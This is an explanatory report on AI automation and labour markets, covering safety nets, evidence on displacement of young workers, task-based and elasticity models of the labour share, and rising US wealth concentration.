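# Could safety nets absorb a rapid fall in labour demand, and would politics share the gains from automation?

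## What is a rapid, concentrated fall in labour demand, and has AI caused one yet?

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. Over two centuries it has raised output and living standards, but some groups of workers have lost their livelihoods to it. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially the chatbots and software agents that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, extends automation to programming, clerical work and other desk work. Most households live on wages, so if employers came to need far less human work, many households would depend on payments from the state, while the state lost part of the wage taxes that fund those payments.

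Labour demand is how much human work employers want to buy at a given wage. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of tasks within it, to a machine or program. Displacement lowers labour demand, but automation can also raise it by making products cheaper, so that customers buy more, and by creating new tasks. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60% of US jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. These effects do not always make up for the lost jobs. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but three jobs are lost because people do not buy more groceries when the checkout is automatic.

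Job losses therefore depend heavily on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a small labour market of 25 firms and 300 job seekers, into which AI "workers" entered at 70% of the human wage. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.5%, but by close to zero when the same cut raised sales by 8%. The model holds wages fixed and its parameters are invented, so it illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate the effect in any real economy. Effects can also differ between workers in the same firm. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, split the change in labour demand after AI adoption into a firm-wide productivity gain and a change in the tasks of each type of worker, so the same firm may want more engineers and fewer clerks.

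The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets such as company shares and land. The labour share can fall while everyone still has a job, if output grows faster than pay.

### Speed, concentration and permanence

The pace of job loss matters as much as the total. In an economy with 160 million jobs, roughly the size of the US payroll, losing 5% of them would mean 8 million lost jobs. That is about 67,000 a month if spread over ten years, or 667,000 a month if it happened in one year. By comparison, US employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

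People who lose those jobs then look for others. If one in six of those still looking finds work each month, the average search lasts six months, and the number out of work settles at about six times the monthly loss.

| Pace of the loss | Average search | Jobs lost per month | Out of work when the losses stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 6 months | 67,000 | 0.4 million (0.25% of jobs) |
| One year | 6 months | 667,000 | 3.6 million (2.2%) |
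| One year | 12 months | 667,000 | 5.2 million (3.2%) |
| Either | No one finds work | as above | 8 million (5%) |

The same loss leaves about nine times as many people out of work when it comes in a year as when it comes more slowly. The third row is probably the more realistic version of the fast case, since ten times as many people would be applying for the openings and each search would take longer. Whether a fall is rapid therefore depends on how quickly people normally move between jobs, and an economy where few employers are hiring can absorb fewer job losses.

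Job losses are harder to absorb through retirement when they are concentrated in a few occupations. With careers of forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, and employers can shrink by that much without dismissing anyone. A 5% loss spread evenly over all occupations and ten years would use only a fifth of those retirements. But if all 8 million losses fell on occupations with 16 million jobs, half the jobs in those occupations would disappear. Even over ten years, that is 5% a year, twice what retirement can cover. Displaced workers would then compete with former colleagues for the same few vacancies, and if they also lived in the same towns, local shops would lose customers. Employers who shrink by not replacing people who leave spare their existing workers, but young people who would have filled those vacancies lose out.

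The table's last row is about permanence. If no one finds new work, a slow loss of jobs eventually leaves as many people out of work as a fast one, except for those who retire in the meantime. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says in its economic policy framework that a temporary shock calls for support that ends with the recovery, while a lasting drop in the need for human work calls for permanent measures. The two are hard to tell apart early on. In Fofanah's simulation, the unemployment gap peaked at 9.1 points just after the AI workers arrived, narrowed to 2.9 by the middle of the run and finished at 4.5. A government that watched only the first half would have concluded that the problem was going away.

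### What each kind of safety net is for

The safety net is the set of public programmes that replace or top up income. Much of it consists of transfers, which are state payments for which the recipient gives nothing in return. The programmes were meant for different groups of people.

Workers, or employers on their behalf, pay into social insurance, and those who suffer a covered misfortune such as job loss or disability draw a benefit that usually depends on past earnings. Means-tested aid, such as food assistance, goes to households whose income (and often savings) falls below a limit, whatever the reason. It aims to prevent destitution, not to preserve anyone's previous standard of living. Universal payments, such as child benefit in many countries, go to everyone in a broad group, regardless of need or work record. They miss few people, and recipients who find a job keep them, but most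 of the money goes to people who were not in hardship.

Unemployment insurance is the programme most relevant to a fall in labour demand, but it is designed for people who are temporarily between two similar jobs. It pays part of the old wage for some months so that a bookkeeper can look for another bookkeeping post without having to take the first job available. That works when few people claim at once and employers are still hiring in the old occupation. If the occupation is shrinking, the benefit is likely to run out before the search ends. It also does not normally help a graduate who has never held a job and so has no past contributions to draw on. Anthropic's plan for unemployment of about 10% would address both gaps by adding monthly payments for people who have exhausted their insurance and for new entrants who cannot find work after a documented search.

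Unemployment insurance is also an automatic stabiliser, meaning a tax or benefit that cushions a fall in income without any new law. When people lose their jobs, they receive benefits and pay less income tax, so household spending falls less than earnings do. In an ordinary recession, benefit spending falls and tax revenue rises again as hiring recovers. After a lasting fall in labour demand, benefit spending would stay high while there were fewer wages to tax.

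### Where things stood in late 2026

By December 2026, US figures showed a weak labour market but no mass unemployment. In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's job growth at 165,000 and unemployment at 4.1%. Employers then cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 jobs off the September and October totals, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% in November.

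The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which includes only those who have work or are looking for it. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. This is a problem for any policy that relies on the unemployment rate as its warning sign. Anthropic's framework relies on it, although it also advises governments to watch participation, wages and the labour share.

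Most of this can be explained without AI. Net immigration is close to zero, so fewer new workers arrive each month, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that recent growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to hold unemployment steady. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Welcome to the new zero'*, reported for *Fortune* that some economists think the number needed may now be near zero. The job changes by sector do not fit an AI shock to office work either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing 13,000, against 5,000 in finance, while manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI. A more worrying sign is the "low hire, low fire" market described by Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, quoted by Rainey. Few people are losing jobs, but those who do face longer searches, as the table's third row shows.

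The best evidence of an AI effect comes from data more detailed than the national totals. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, to follow full-time staff at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, a rating of how far a large language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022.

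They found no widespread displacement across all ages. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

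The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs for young workers came from hiring rather than faster dismissals, as separation rates fell in both groups. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. Base pay hardly changed.

The researchers call these facts descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Several rival explanations fail their tests. Dropping technology firms, or allowing for remote work and for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, leaves most of the gap in place. Others do more damage:

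- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. AI may simply be best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic and began to fall back before ChatGPT existed. Of the 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undo that boom. The other 17 go beyond it.
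- **National data.** For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

The last of these seems the most serious because it casts doubt on the size of the effect as well as its cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find the discrepancy mainly in education, health care and public administration, and attribute part of it to revised survey weights.

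European evidence raises a different doubt. If AI were reducing employment, one would expect to see the effect first at the firms that use it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among early-career workers but no strong link to which firms had adopted AI, according to a literature review by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the central bank in October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that such comparisons have problems too, because firms that adopt AI already differ from the rest and others may cut hiring in anticipation.

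Unemployment among new graduates has not jumped either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They found no significant rise relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting those who want a job but have stopped searching. This is compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a junior programmer reduces employment in exposed occupations without being unemployed. Growth in less exposed jobs did offset most of the loss among 22- to 25-year-olds.

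AI has not yet caused a rapid, concentrated fall in labour demand in the United States. It may have caused a slow one, only among people at the start of their careers, by leading firms to open fewer vacancies. The data could also be too early to show a larger effect. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, AI explains little of the decline up to then, and the payroll records cover only six months of the period since it became good enough.

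### What experts expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the best-known warning, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. A report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office goes further, putting nearly 100 million US jobs at risk over ten years. That would be over 800,000 jobs a month for a decade, a faster rate than in the one-year case in the table. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited by Tawil, instead think that large economic effects will take decades because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Amodei and Huang both sell the technology but disagree about its effects, so commercial interest alone does not explain either view.

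Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists along with AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The economists mostly expected growth and employment to stay close to their historical trends, although they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. That included a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The survey closed in February 2026, so these odds don't reflect what AI systems have done since.

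Even in the rapid case in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected labour force participation to decline without collapsing, from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. AI would cause about half of the decline, or some 10 million lost jobs. The economists' 80% range for 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The forecast for unemployment in the rapid case was only about 6%. Most of the people who lost work would have stopped looking for it, and unemployment insurance generally pays only those who are still searching.

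## How could automation move income and wealth to the owners of capital?

Automation can change how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital (the machines, software, buildings and other assets used in production). How much the division changes depends first on what happens to pay when a machine takes over a task.

### From one task to the whole wage bill

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or capital. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. The wage bill, everything employers pay for work, is output multiplied by the labour share.

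Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks, so the wage bill is 60. If machines take over six of those tasks, the labour share falls to 54%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. The machines also do the work more cheaply, which raises output and therefore demand for people in the 54 tasks they still do (the productivity effect). The wage bill returns to 60 only if output reaches about 111.

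Whether it does depends on how much money the machines save. If they cut the cost of the six tasks by 30%, output rises by about 2% and the wage bill falls to about 55. If they cut the cost by 90%, output rises by about 15% and the wage bill ends up at about 62. Machines that save little are therefore a bigger threat to wages than machines that save a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example, because it replaced people without doing the job much better. The same machine also saves more where wages are high and workers are scarce, which may be why automation seems to have harmed workers less in ageing countries such as Germany and Japan than in the United States.

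Automation alone would steadily reduce the range of tasks people do. New tasks expand it again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. As machines spread across American farms between 1850 and 1870, labour's share of income in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. But overall demand for labour rose as work moved into industry, where wages made up a larger share of income. Labour's share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

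For more recent decades they estimated how much each effect changed labour demand in the US private sector. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced it by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly, so cheaper production did less to raise labour demand. They estimated displacement indirectly, by attributing to automation any fall in an industry's labour share beyond what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain. Higher profit margins would produce the same kind of fall, so they may account for some of the apparent speed-up in displacement.

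### How easily capital replaces labour

In the task model, machines take over new kinds of work. The capital share can also change when firms buy more of the machines they already use, and this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital.

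When the elasticity is below one, extra capital soon runs short of people to work with it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. The return on each machine then falls faster than the number of machines grows, so owners as a group receive a smaller share of income. When the elasticity is above one, the return falls more slowly than the stock grows, and the owners' share rises. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to wages changes in proportion to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Starting from a capital share of 40%, the formula gives these results:

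| Elasticity | Capital per worker doubles | Capital per worker rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 68% |

Most estimates for past economies are below one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, and Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, describes the typical estimate as well below one. At those values, the rich cannot take over an economy just by saving more, because their saving lowers their returns and raises wages.

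AI can take over tasks one at a time, which lowers the labour share in the task model whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, unless new tasks make up for it. AI could also push that elasticity above one, and then nothing would stop the capital share from rising. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe two cases. If AI remains a tool that needs a person, it becomes plentiful and cheap, and its share of income shrinks towards zero while people keep a stable share. If AI can do every essential task alone, the labour share falls towards zero. They expect most of the income would then go to the owners of chips and robots, because hardware would be scarce while software can be copied almost for free.

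### Who receives the extra income

A higher capital share makes incomes more unequal because far fewer people own much capital than earn wages. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, output is 100, of which 60 is wages. The richest tenth of people earn 30% of wages and own 90% of capital. Output then rises to 150. In the first case total wages stay at 60, and in the second they grow in line with output.

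| | Before | After, wages unchanged | After, wages keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Capital income | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Top tenth's income | 54 (54%) | 99 (66%) | 81 (54%) |
| Everyone else's income | 46 (46%) | 51 (34%) | 69 (46%) |

If wages stay the same, 45 of the extra 50 goes to the top tenth. The other nine-tenths gain the remaining 5 from the little capital they own, so neither group is poorer on average. Wages could fall to about 52 before the other nine-tenths were worse off as a group. But that group includes both people who kept their jobs and people who lost them, and a displaced worker with no shares loses their wages and gains nothing from capital.

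The 90% is close to the real figure for company shares. The richest tenth of American households own about 93% of publicly traded stock, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Housing is more widely owned. The jump in the capital share from 40% to 60% is far larger than any the United States has seen in recent decades.

### Why the gap could keep growing

The example keeps ownership fixed, but a change in who owns capital could widen the gap more than a change in how much income capital earns. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) describes two ways in which worker-replacing technology widens inequality. First, inventors and their investors collect a surplus above their costs. Second, the technology changes the value of other people's work and property, lowering some wages and raising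 the return on whatever the machines need, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the extra output could let everyone gain if a government can compensate the losers cheaply, but without compensation some workers end up poorer than before.

**Higher returns.** *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation raises the return on wealth. Households in the model build up fortunes by saving but lose them at random moments, for example because a business fails or an heir spends the money. Automation raises the demand for capital, and households supply more only if they earn a higher return. The return therefore rises and stays higher, so fortunes grow faster before they are lost, and wealth becomes more concentrated at the top.

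A small change in the return on wealth adds up over time. In one numerical example, Moll and colleagues raise the capital share from 34.5% to 43%, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014, and the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2% a year. A fortune left fully invested for forty years would be about 30% larger at the higher rate.

Their explanation for wages rests on an accounting rule that holds in any competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output:

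*productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of using capital*

Any productivity gain therefore goes either to workers or to owners. In the same example, automation raises productivity by only 2.5%, and a rise of about one percentage point in the yearly cost of using capital more than absorbs this gain. Output ends up 11% higher, but average wages are 3% lower in 2020 and still 1% lower in the long run.

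In a fuller version of the model, automation of routine jobs accounts for about 75% of the measured rise in inequality at the very top of the US income distribution since 1980. That figure is better read as an upper estimate, because it is based on the assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, which other researchers dispute.

Returns also differ from one household to another. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gave each simulated household its own rate of return, which tended to persist from year to year. These differences were enough to give the richest 1% about 24% of the wealth, without any assumption about greed or talent. Inequality in the simulation depended mainly on how far returns differed.

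**Profits of a few dominant firms.** Ordinary returns on robots should shrink as competitors build more of them, but the profits of a company whose AI model nobody can match may not. Those profits are economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep an asset or firm in use. Wossnig separates the two kinds of income and puts the AI owners' rent at about an eighth of output. The rent would reach about a quarter of output if the leading firms gained pricing power as automation spread. Both shares depend on the chosen settings, so they illustrate how large the rent could be and are not forecasts.

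However, a monopoly on AI could limit the fall in displaced workers' wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. A worker whom AI can replace cannot earn more than the AI costs, so that worker's pay falls as AI gets cheaper. A monopolist keeps the price high, so firms adopt less AI and replaceable workers' wages fall less. Output is also lower, which leaves less to share.

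Automation also affects groups of workers differently in their model, which has no machinery for anyone to own. Under competition, the engineers and researchers who build AI gain most, because their pay rises faster than output. Wages rise in line with output for people whom AI neither replaces nor needs for its construction, such as nurses and teachers. Workers whom AI can replace become poorer in absolute terms. An economy could therefore become much more unequal even if the labour share did not change.

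**Inheritance.** Today most people start adult life with little wealth and save out of their wages, so a young person with a good salary can overtake the heir to a modest fortune. If wages became a small part of income, this would become harder, and a child's economic position would depend mostly on how much their parents owned and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel add that new founders' fortunes now displace some old ones, and that this would stop if AI systems founded the companies, because whoever owned the systems would own the companies.

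### An economy where machines can do everything

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, consider the extreme case of these channels. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below one, so extra capital raised wages enough to offset its owners' gains. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above one if machines could replace people in every job. Extra capital would then no longer raise wages that much, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

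Full automation could make income extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, is 0.42 for US income before taxes and benefits. By one estimate, it might settle near 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

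Trammell and Patel do not expect wealth inequality to level off, because the rich save a larger part of their income and some of the best investments are open only to them. Privately held firms owned 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and own about 19% now, and many AI companies grow large before small investors can buy their shares. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation, because it is not used to produce computers, robots or energy.

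This argument holds only if people accept a machine-made version of nearly everything as a close substitute for the human one. If some important service still required human workers, Trammell and Patel agree that demand for labour would "go off the charts" and the labour share could even rise. They also assume that machines become plentiful, that property rights last for generations, and that governments do not redistribute. They describe what would happen if policy did not change, and they do not say when full automation will come.

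Albrecht replies that past estimates of the elasticity are too low for a spiral of this kind, so the spiral would happen only if AI made it easier for firms to replace people with machines. Those estimates can't show whether AI will do that, because they come from economies where machines could do only some of the work. But Trammell and Patel don't measure a rise in the elasticity either; they infer that it will rise from what they expect AI to be able to do.

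Other critics doubt that today's property rules would survive such a change. The technology writer Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI does all the work while property law stays stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He expects people to invent new kinds of valued work, as they did when most farm jobs disappeared, and considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world in which a few people hoard capital. A reader commenting under the essay suggests that AI systems would understand new kinds of assets better than any human investor, so even today's rich would end up with almost nothing. Both objections weaken the prediction that future wealth will belong to the heirs of current shareholders, but neither gives people without assets a reason to feel secure.

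### Why wages might rise anyway

Economists have disagreed for two centuries about whether machinery harms workers. David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that it was no threat to them, but he had changed his position by 1821 (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning 2017) makes the most careful modern case for optimism. It examines whether any form of technology can make workers poorer on average.

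Their reasoning uses the same accounting as Moll and colleagues. New technology creates a gain, and the gain must go to workers or to owners of capital. If the technology makes new machines cheaper relative to the things people buy, old machines lose value and their owners cannot keep the gain. Any extra machines earn only what they add to output, so their returns do not come out of anyone's wages. What is left goes to labour, and average wages rise. From this Caselli and Manning derive three results:

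- Average real wages rise if the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, does not increase relative to the price of consumer goods. Most data show that it has been falling.
- Even if that condition fails, at least one type of worker must gain.
- If people can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains, because wages in different occupations then rise and fall together.

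These are mathematical results, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject an assumption. Caselli and Manning assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive and that the interest rate does not change, and they explain how each assumption could fail. If robots needed a rare mineral, the gain could go to whoever owned the mines. If AI allowed firms to raise their profit margins, wages could fall. A higher interest rate would pass part of the gain to owners of capital, although they saw no reason why technology would raise it.

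Moll and colleagues later offered a reason, which is that savers in their model provide more capital only at a higher return. The main disagreement seems to be over how much the supply of capital responds to the return. If any rise in the return brings in enough saving to cancel it, workers eventually receive the whole productivity gain. Otherwise, owners keep some of it. Interest on government bonds has fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points. That supports their view, though rising profit margins could explain part of the increase.

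The other weak point is the assumption that workers can move freely between occupations. Caselli and Manning have in mind people choosing a career at the start of working life, and over decades large numbers of workers have moved between occupations without big changes in relative pay. But the assumption does not fit a 50-year-old bookkeeper whose occupation disappears within a few years. Caselli and Manning's first result concerns only the average wage, and they accept that most workers could lose while it rises.

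Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a falling labour share can raise wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so a smaller share of a much larger output can pay more. They prove that, in a competitive economy, there is a labour share that gives the highest wage, and that this share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the fall in the labour share.

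The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the estimate is much less secure. Autor and Kausik's formula for the gain from using more capital contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros. Counting capital in thousands of dollars would shrink that logarithm and could turn it negative, which would reverse the finding. In the task model, the gain depends on how much cheaper a machine is than the person it replaces, which is the same in any unit. Autor and Kausik also say that their result would not hold if market power had pushed the labour share down, in which case they would expect wages to fall too.

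Two common arguments for optimism fit into the same framework. One is that workers gain as customers. When automation cuts costs, prices fall, and people spend what they save on other things that someone has to produce. Displaced workers gain this way only if there is enough competition to force firms to pass on the savings, and only if they buy what AI makes cheaper. Caselli and Manning assume that rich and poor divide their spending in the same way, but a household that spends most of its income on rent gains little from cheap software. Lower prices are also not an extra gain in the worked example above, because it already measures output and wages by what they can buy. If workers received the full benefit of falling prices in that example, their wages would be worth 90, not 60.

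The other argument is that some human services will stay scarce. If machines make most goods almost free, people will spend more on services that still need a person, such as nursing, teaching or live performance, and pay in those jobs will rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is the same mechanism as an elasticity below one, applied to the whole economy. The argument fails if people come to regard an AI tutor or nurse as nearly as good as a human one. Until then, the effect protects people who already do such work more than those who would have to retrain for it.

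Rapid automation also weakens the optimistic case. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have fully adjusted to a technology and leave out the transition. Moll and colleagues find that even in the standard version of the model, where workers eventually receive the whole gain, the return on wealth rises temporarily while firms build the new machines. During those years, owners of capital receive more of the gain than they eventually keep, and workers who need to replace a lost wage have to wait for their share.

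## Is the widening gap between rich and poor evidence that this is happening?

If automation were already moving income from workers to owners, wealth would be growing more concentrated at the top, as it is in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth, the largest share since Federal Reserve records began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The richest 0.1% held 15%, and the poorer half held 2.3%. Wealth here means net worth, or what a household owns minus what it owes.

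The Fed's dollar figures give the same shares. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the top 0.1% hold nearly $28 trillion and the rest of the top 1% hold $32.5 trillion. Together they hold about $60 trillion of the nearly $186 trillion that *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) reports for all households. The top 1%'s share of net worth rose from 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.7% a year later, according to *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, 2026).

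Meanwhile the labour share has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Some of the latest drop may be temporary, because output per hour was growing at an annual rate of about 5% that quarter and pay usually takes time to catch up with a jump in productivity.

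The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of the world's adults own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half about 2%. The richest tenth of US households own 69% of the country's wealth, so wealth is divided almost as unequally within the United States as across the whole world.

### How much of the gap is share prices?

Most of the recent widening comes from the stock market. Ensign and Lahart report that shares and mutual funds accounted for about $10 trillion of the $14.5 trillion that the top 0.1% gained between the end of 2019 and mid-2026. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, shares accounted for $10.7 trillion of the $12.8 trillion rise in US household wealth, according to Megaw (2026) in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*.

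The quarterly wealth of the top 0.1% closely follows share prices. According to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), their shares and funds were worth $13.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.2 trillion in the second. Their net worth rose by about the same $2.9 trillion. In the quarter before that rise, the value of their shares and their net worth had both slipped. Automation doesn't explain these swings, because workers don't lose tasks to machines in one quarter and regain them in the next.

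The top 1% own about 51% of all shares and funds, or some $33 trillion. By a rough calculation, if share prices fell by 30% and nothing else changed, the top 1% would hold about 30.3% of wealth, less than in the third quarter of 2024. The wealth gap would have narrowed without any displaced worker finding a job.

Share prices could still carry information about automation, because investors pay for the profits they expect a company to earn. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, listed its shares in June 2026. Buyers of such shares may expect AI to replace workers or to create products that nobody sells today, and they may be wrong. The average top 0.1% household now owns 7.7 times as much as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, the highest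 ratio on record. The earlier peaks were 6.5 in 1998 and 6.3 in late 2007, and both booms ended in a crash.

Over a longer period, the link to workers' pay is stronger. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) estimates that 40% of the rise in the value of US corporate shares per person from 1989 to 2017 came from a shift of income towards shareholders, mostly at the expense of pay, and only 25% from economic growth. The estimate does not identify why income shifted. Automation would have that effect, but weaker unions or less competition would also.

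The Fed's wealth figures also have limits that matter for this question:

- **AI shares.** Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the data cannot reveal whether the top 0.1% own more AI stocks than other rich households, because the method gives every group the same mix of shares.
- **Private companies.** The Fed's "corporate equities" include privately held corporations, as the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page explains. Some of the gain is therefore an estimate of what such firms would fetch.
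- **Forecasts.** The Fed surveys household finances every three years and forecasts the split between groups for later quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The mid-2026 shares came out in September, before the results of the 2025 survey, so they presumably rest on the survey of 2022.

In its summary of the new survey, however, the Fed described wealth inequality as "little changed" between 2022 and 2025 (quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree*, 2026). Share prices rose strongly after the survey year, so this finding and the record share could both be right. The record share should still be treated as provisional until the Fed incorporates the new survey into its quarterly estimates.

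### What happened at the bottom?

The poorer half of households has gained more in percentage terms since 2019 than any other group, which Ensign and Lahart attribute to rising house prices and pandemic relief. Its wealth must have more than doubled, since that of the top 0.1% did, but it started from very little. A doubling to about $4 trillion is a gain of roughly $30,000 per household, compared with about $106 million in the top 0.1%. The ratio between the two groups' wealth has therefore fallen, but the gap in dollars is much larger.

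The gains at the bottom are also fragile. The bottom half's share of wealth fell below 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s, because most of what these households own is a mortgaged home. Bureaucracy Times reports from the survey that median net worth in the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 in 2022 to $1,700 in 2025, and that the share of families who had fallen behind on a loan payment rose from 12.2% to 19.6%. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) links the missed payments to inflation.

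Income inequality moved in the opposite direction from top wealth. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that income inequality decreased slightly, with median family income rising by 7% after inflation and mean income falling by 6%. Much of this probably comes from the choice of starting year. The survey records income from the previous year, so the 2022 round covered 2021, when Americans cashed in such large gains on shares and other assets that top incomes were bound to look lower three years later.

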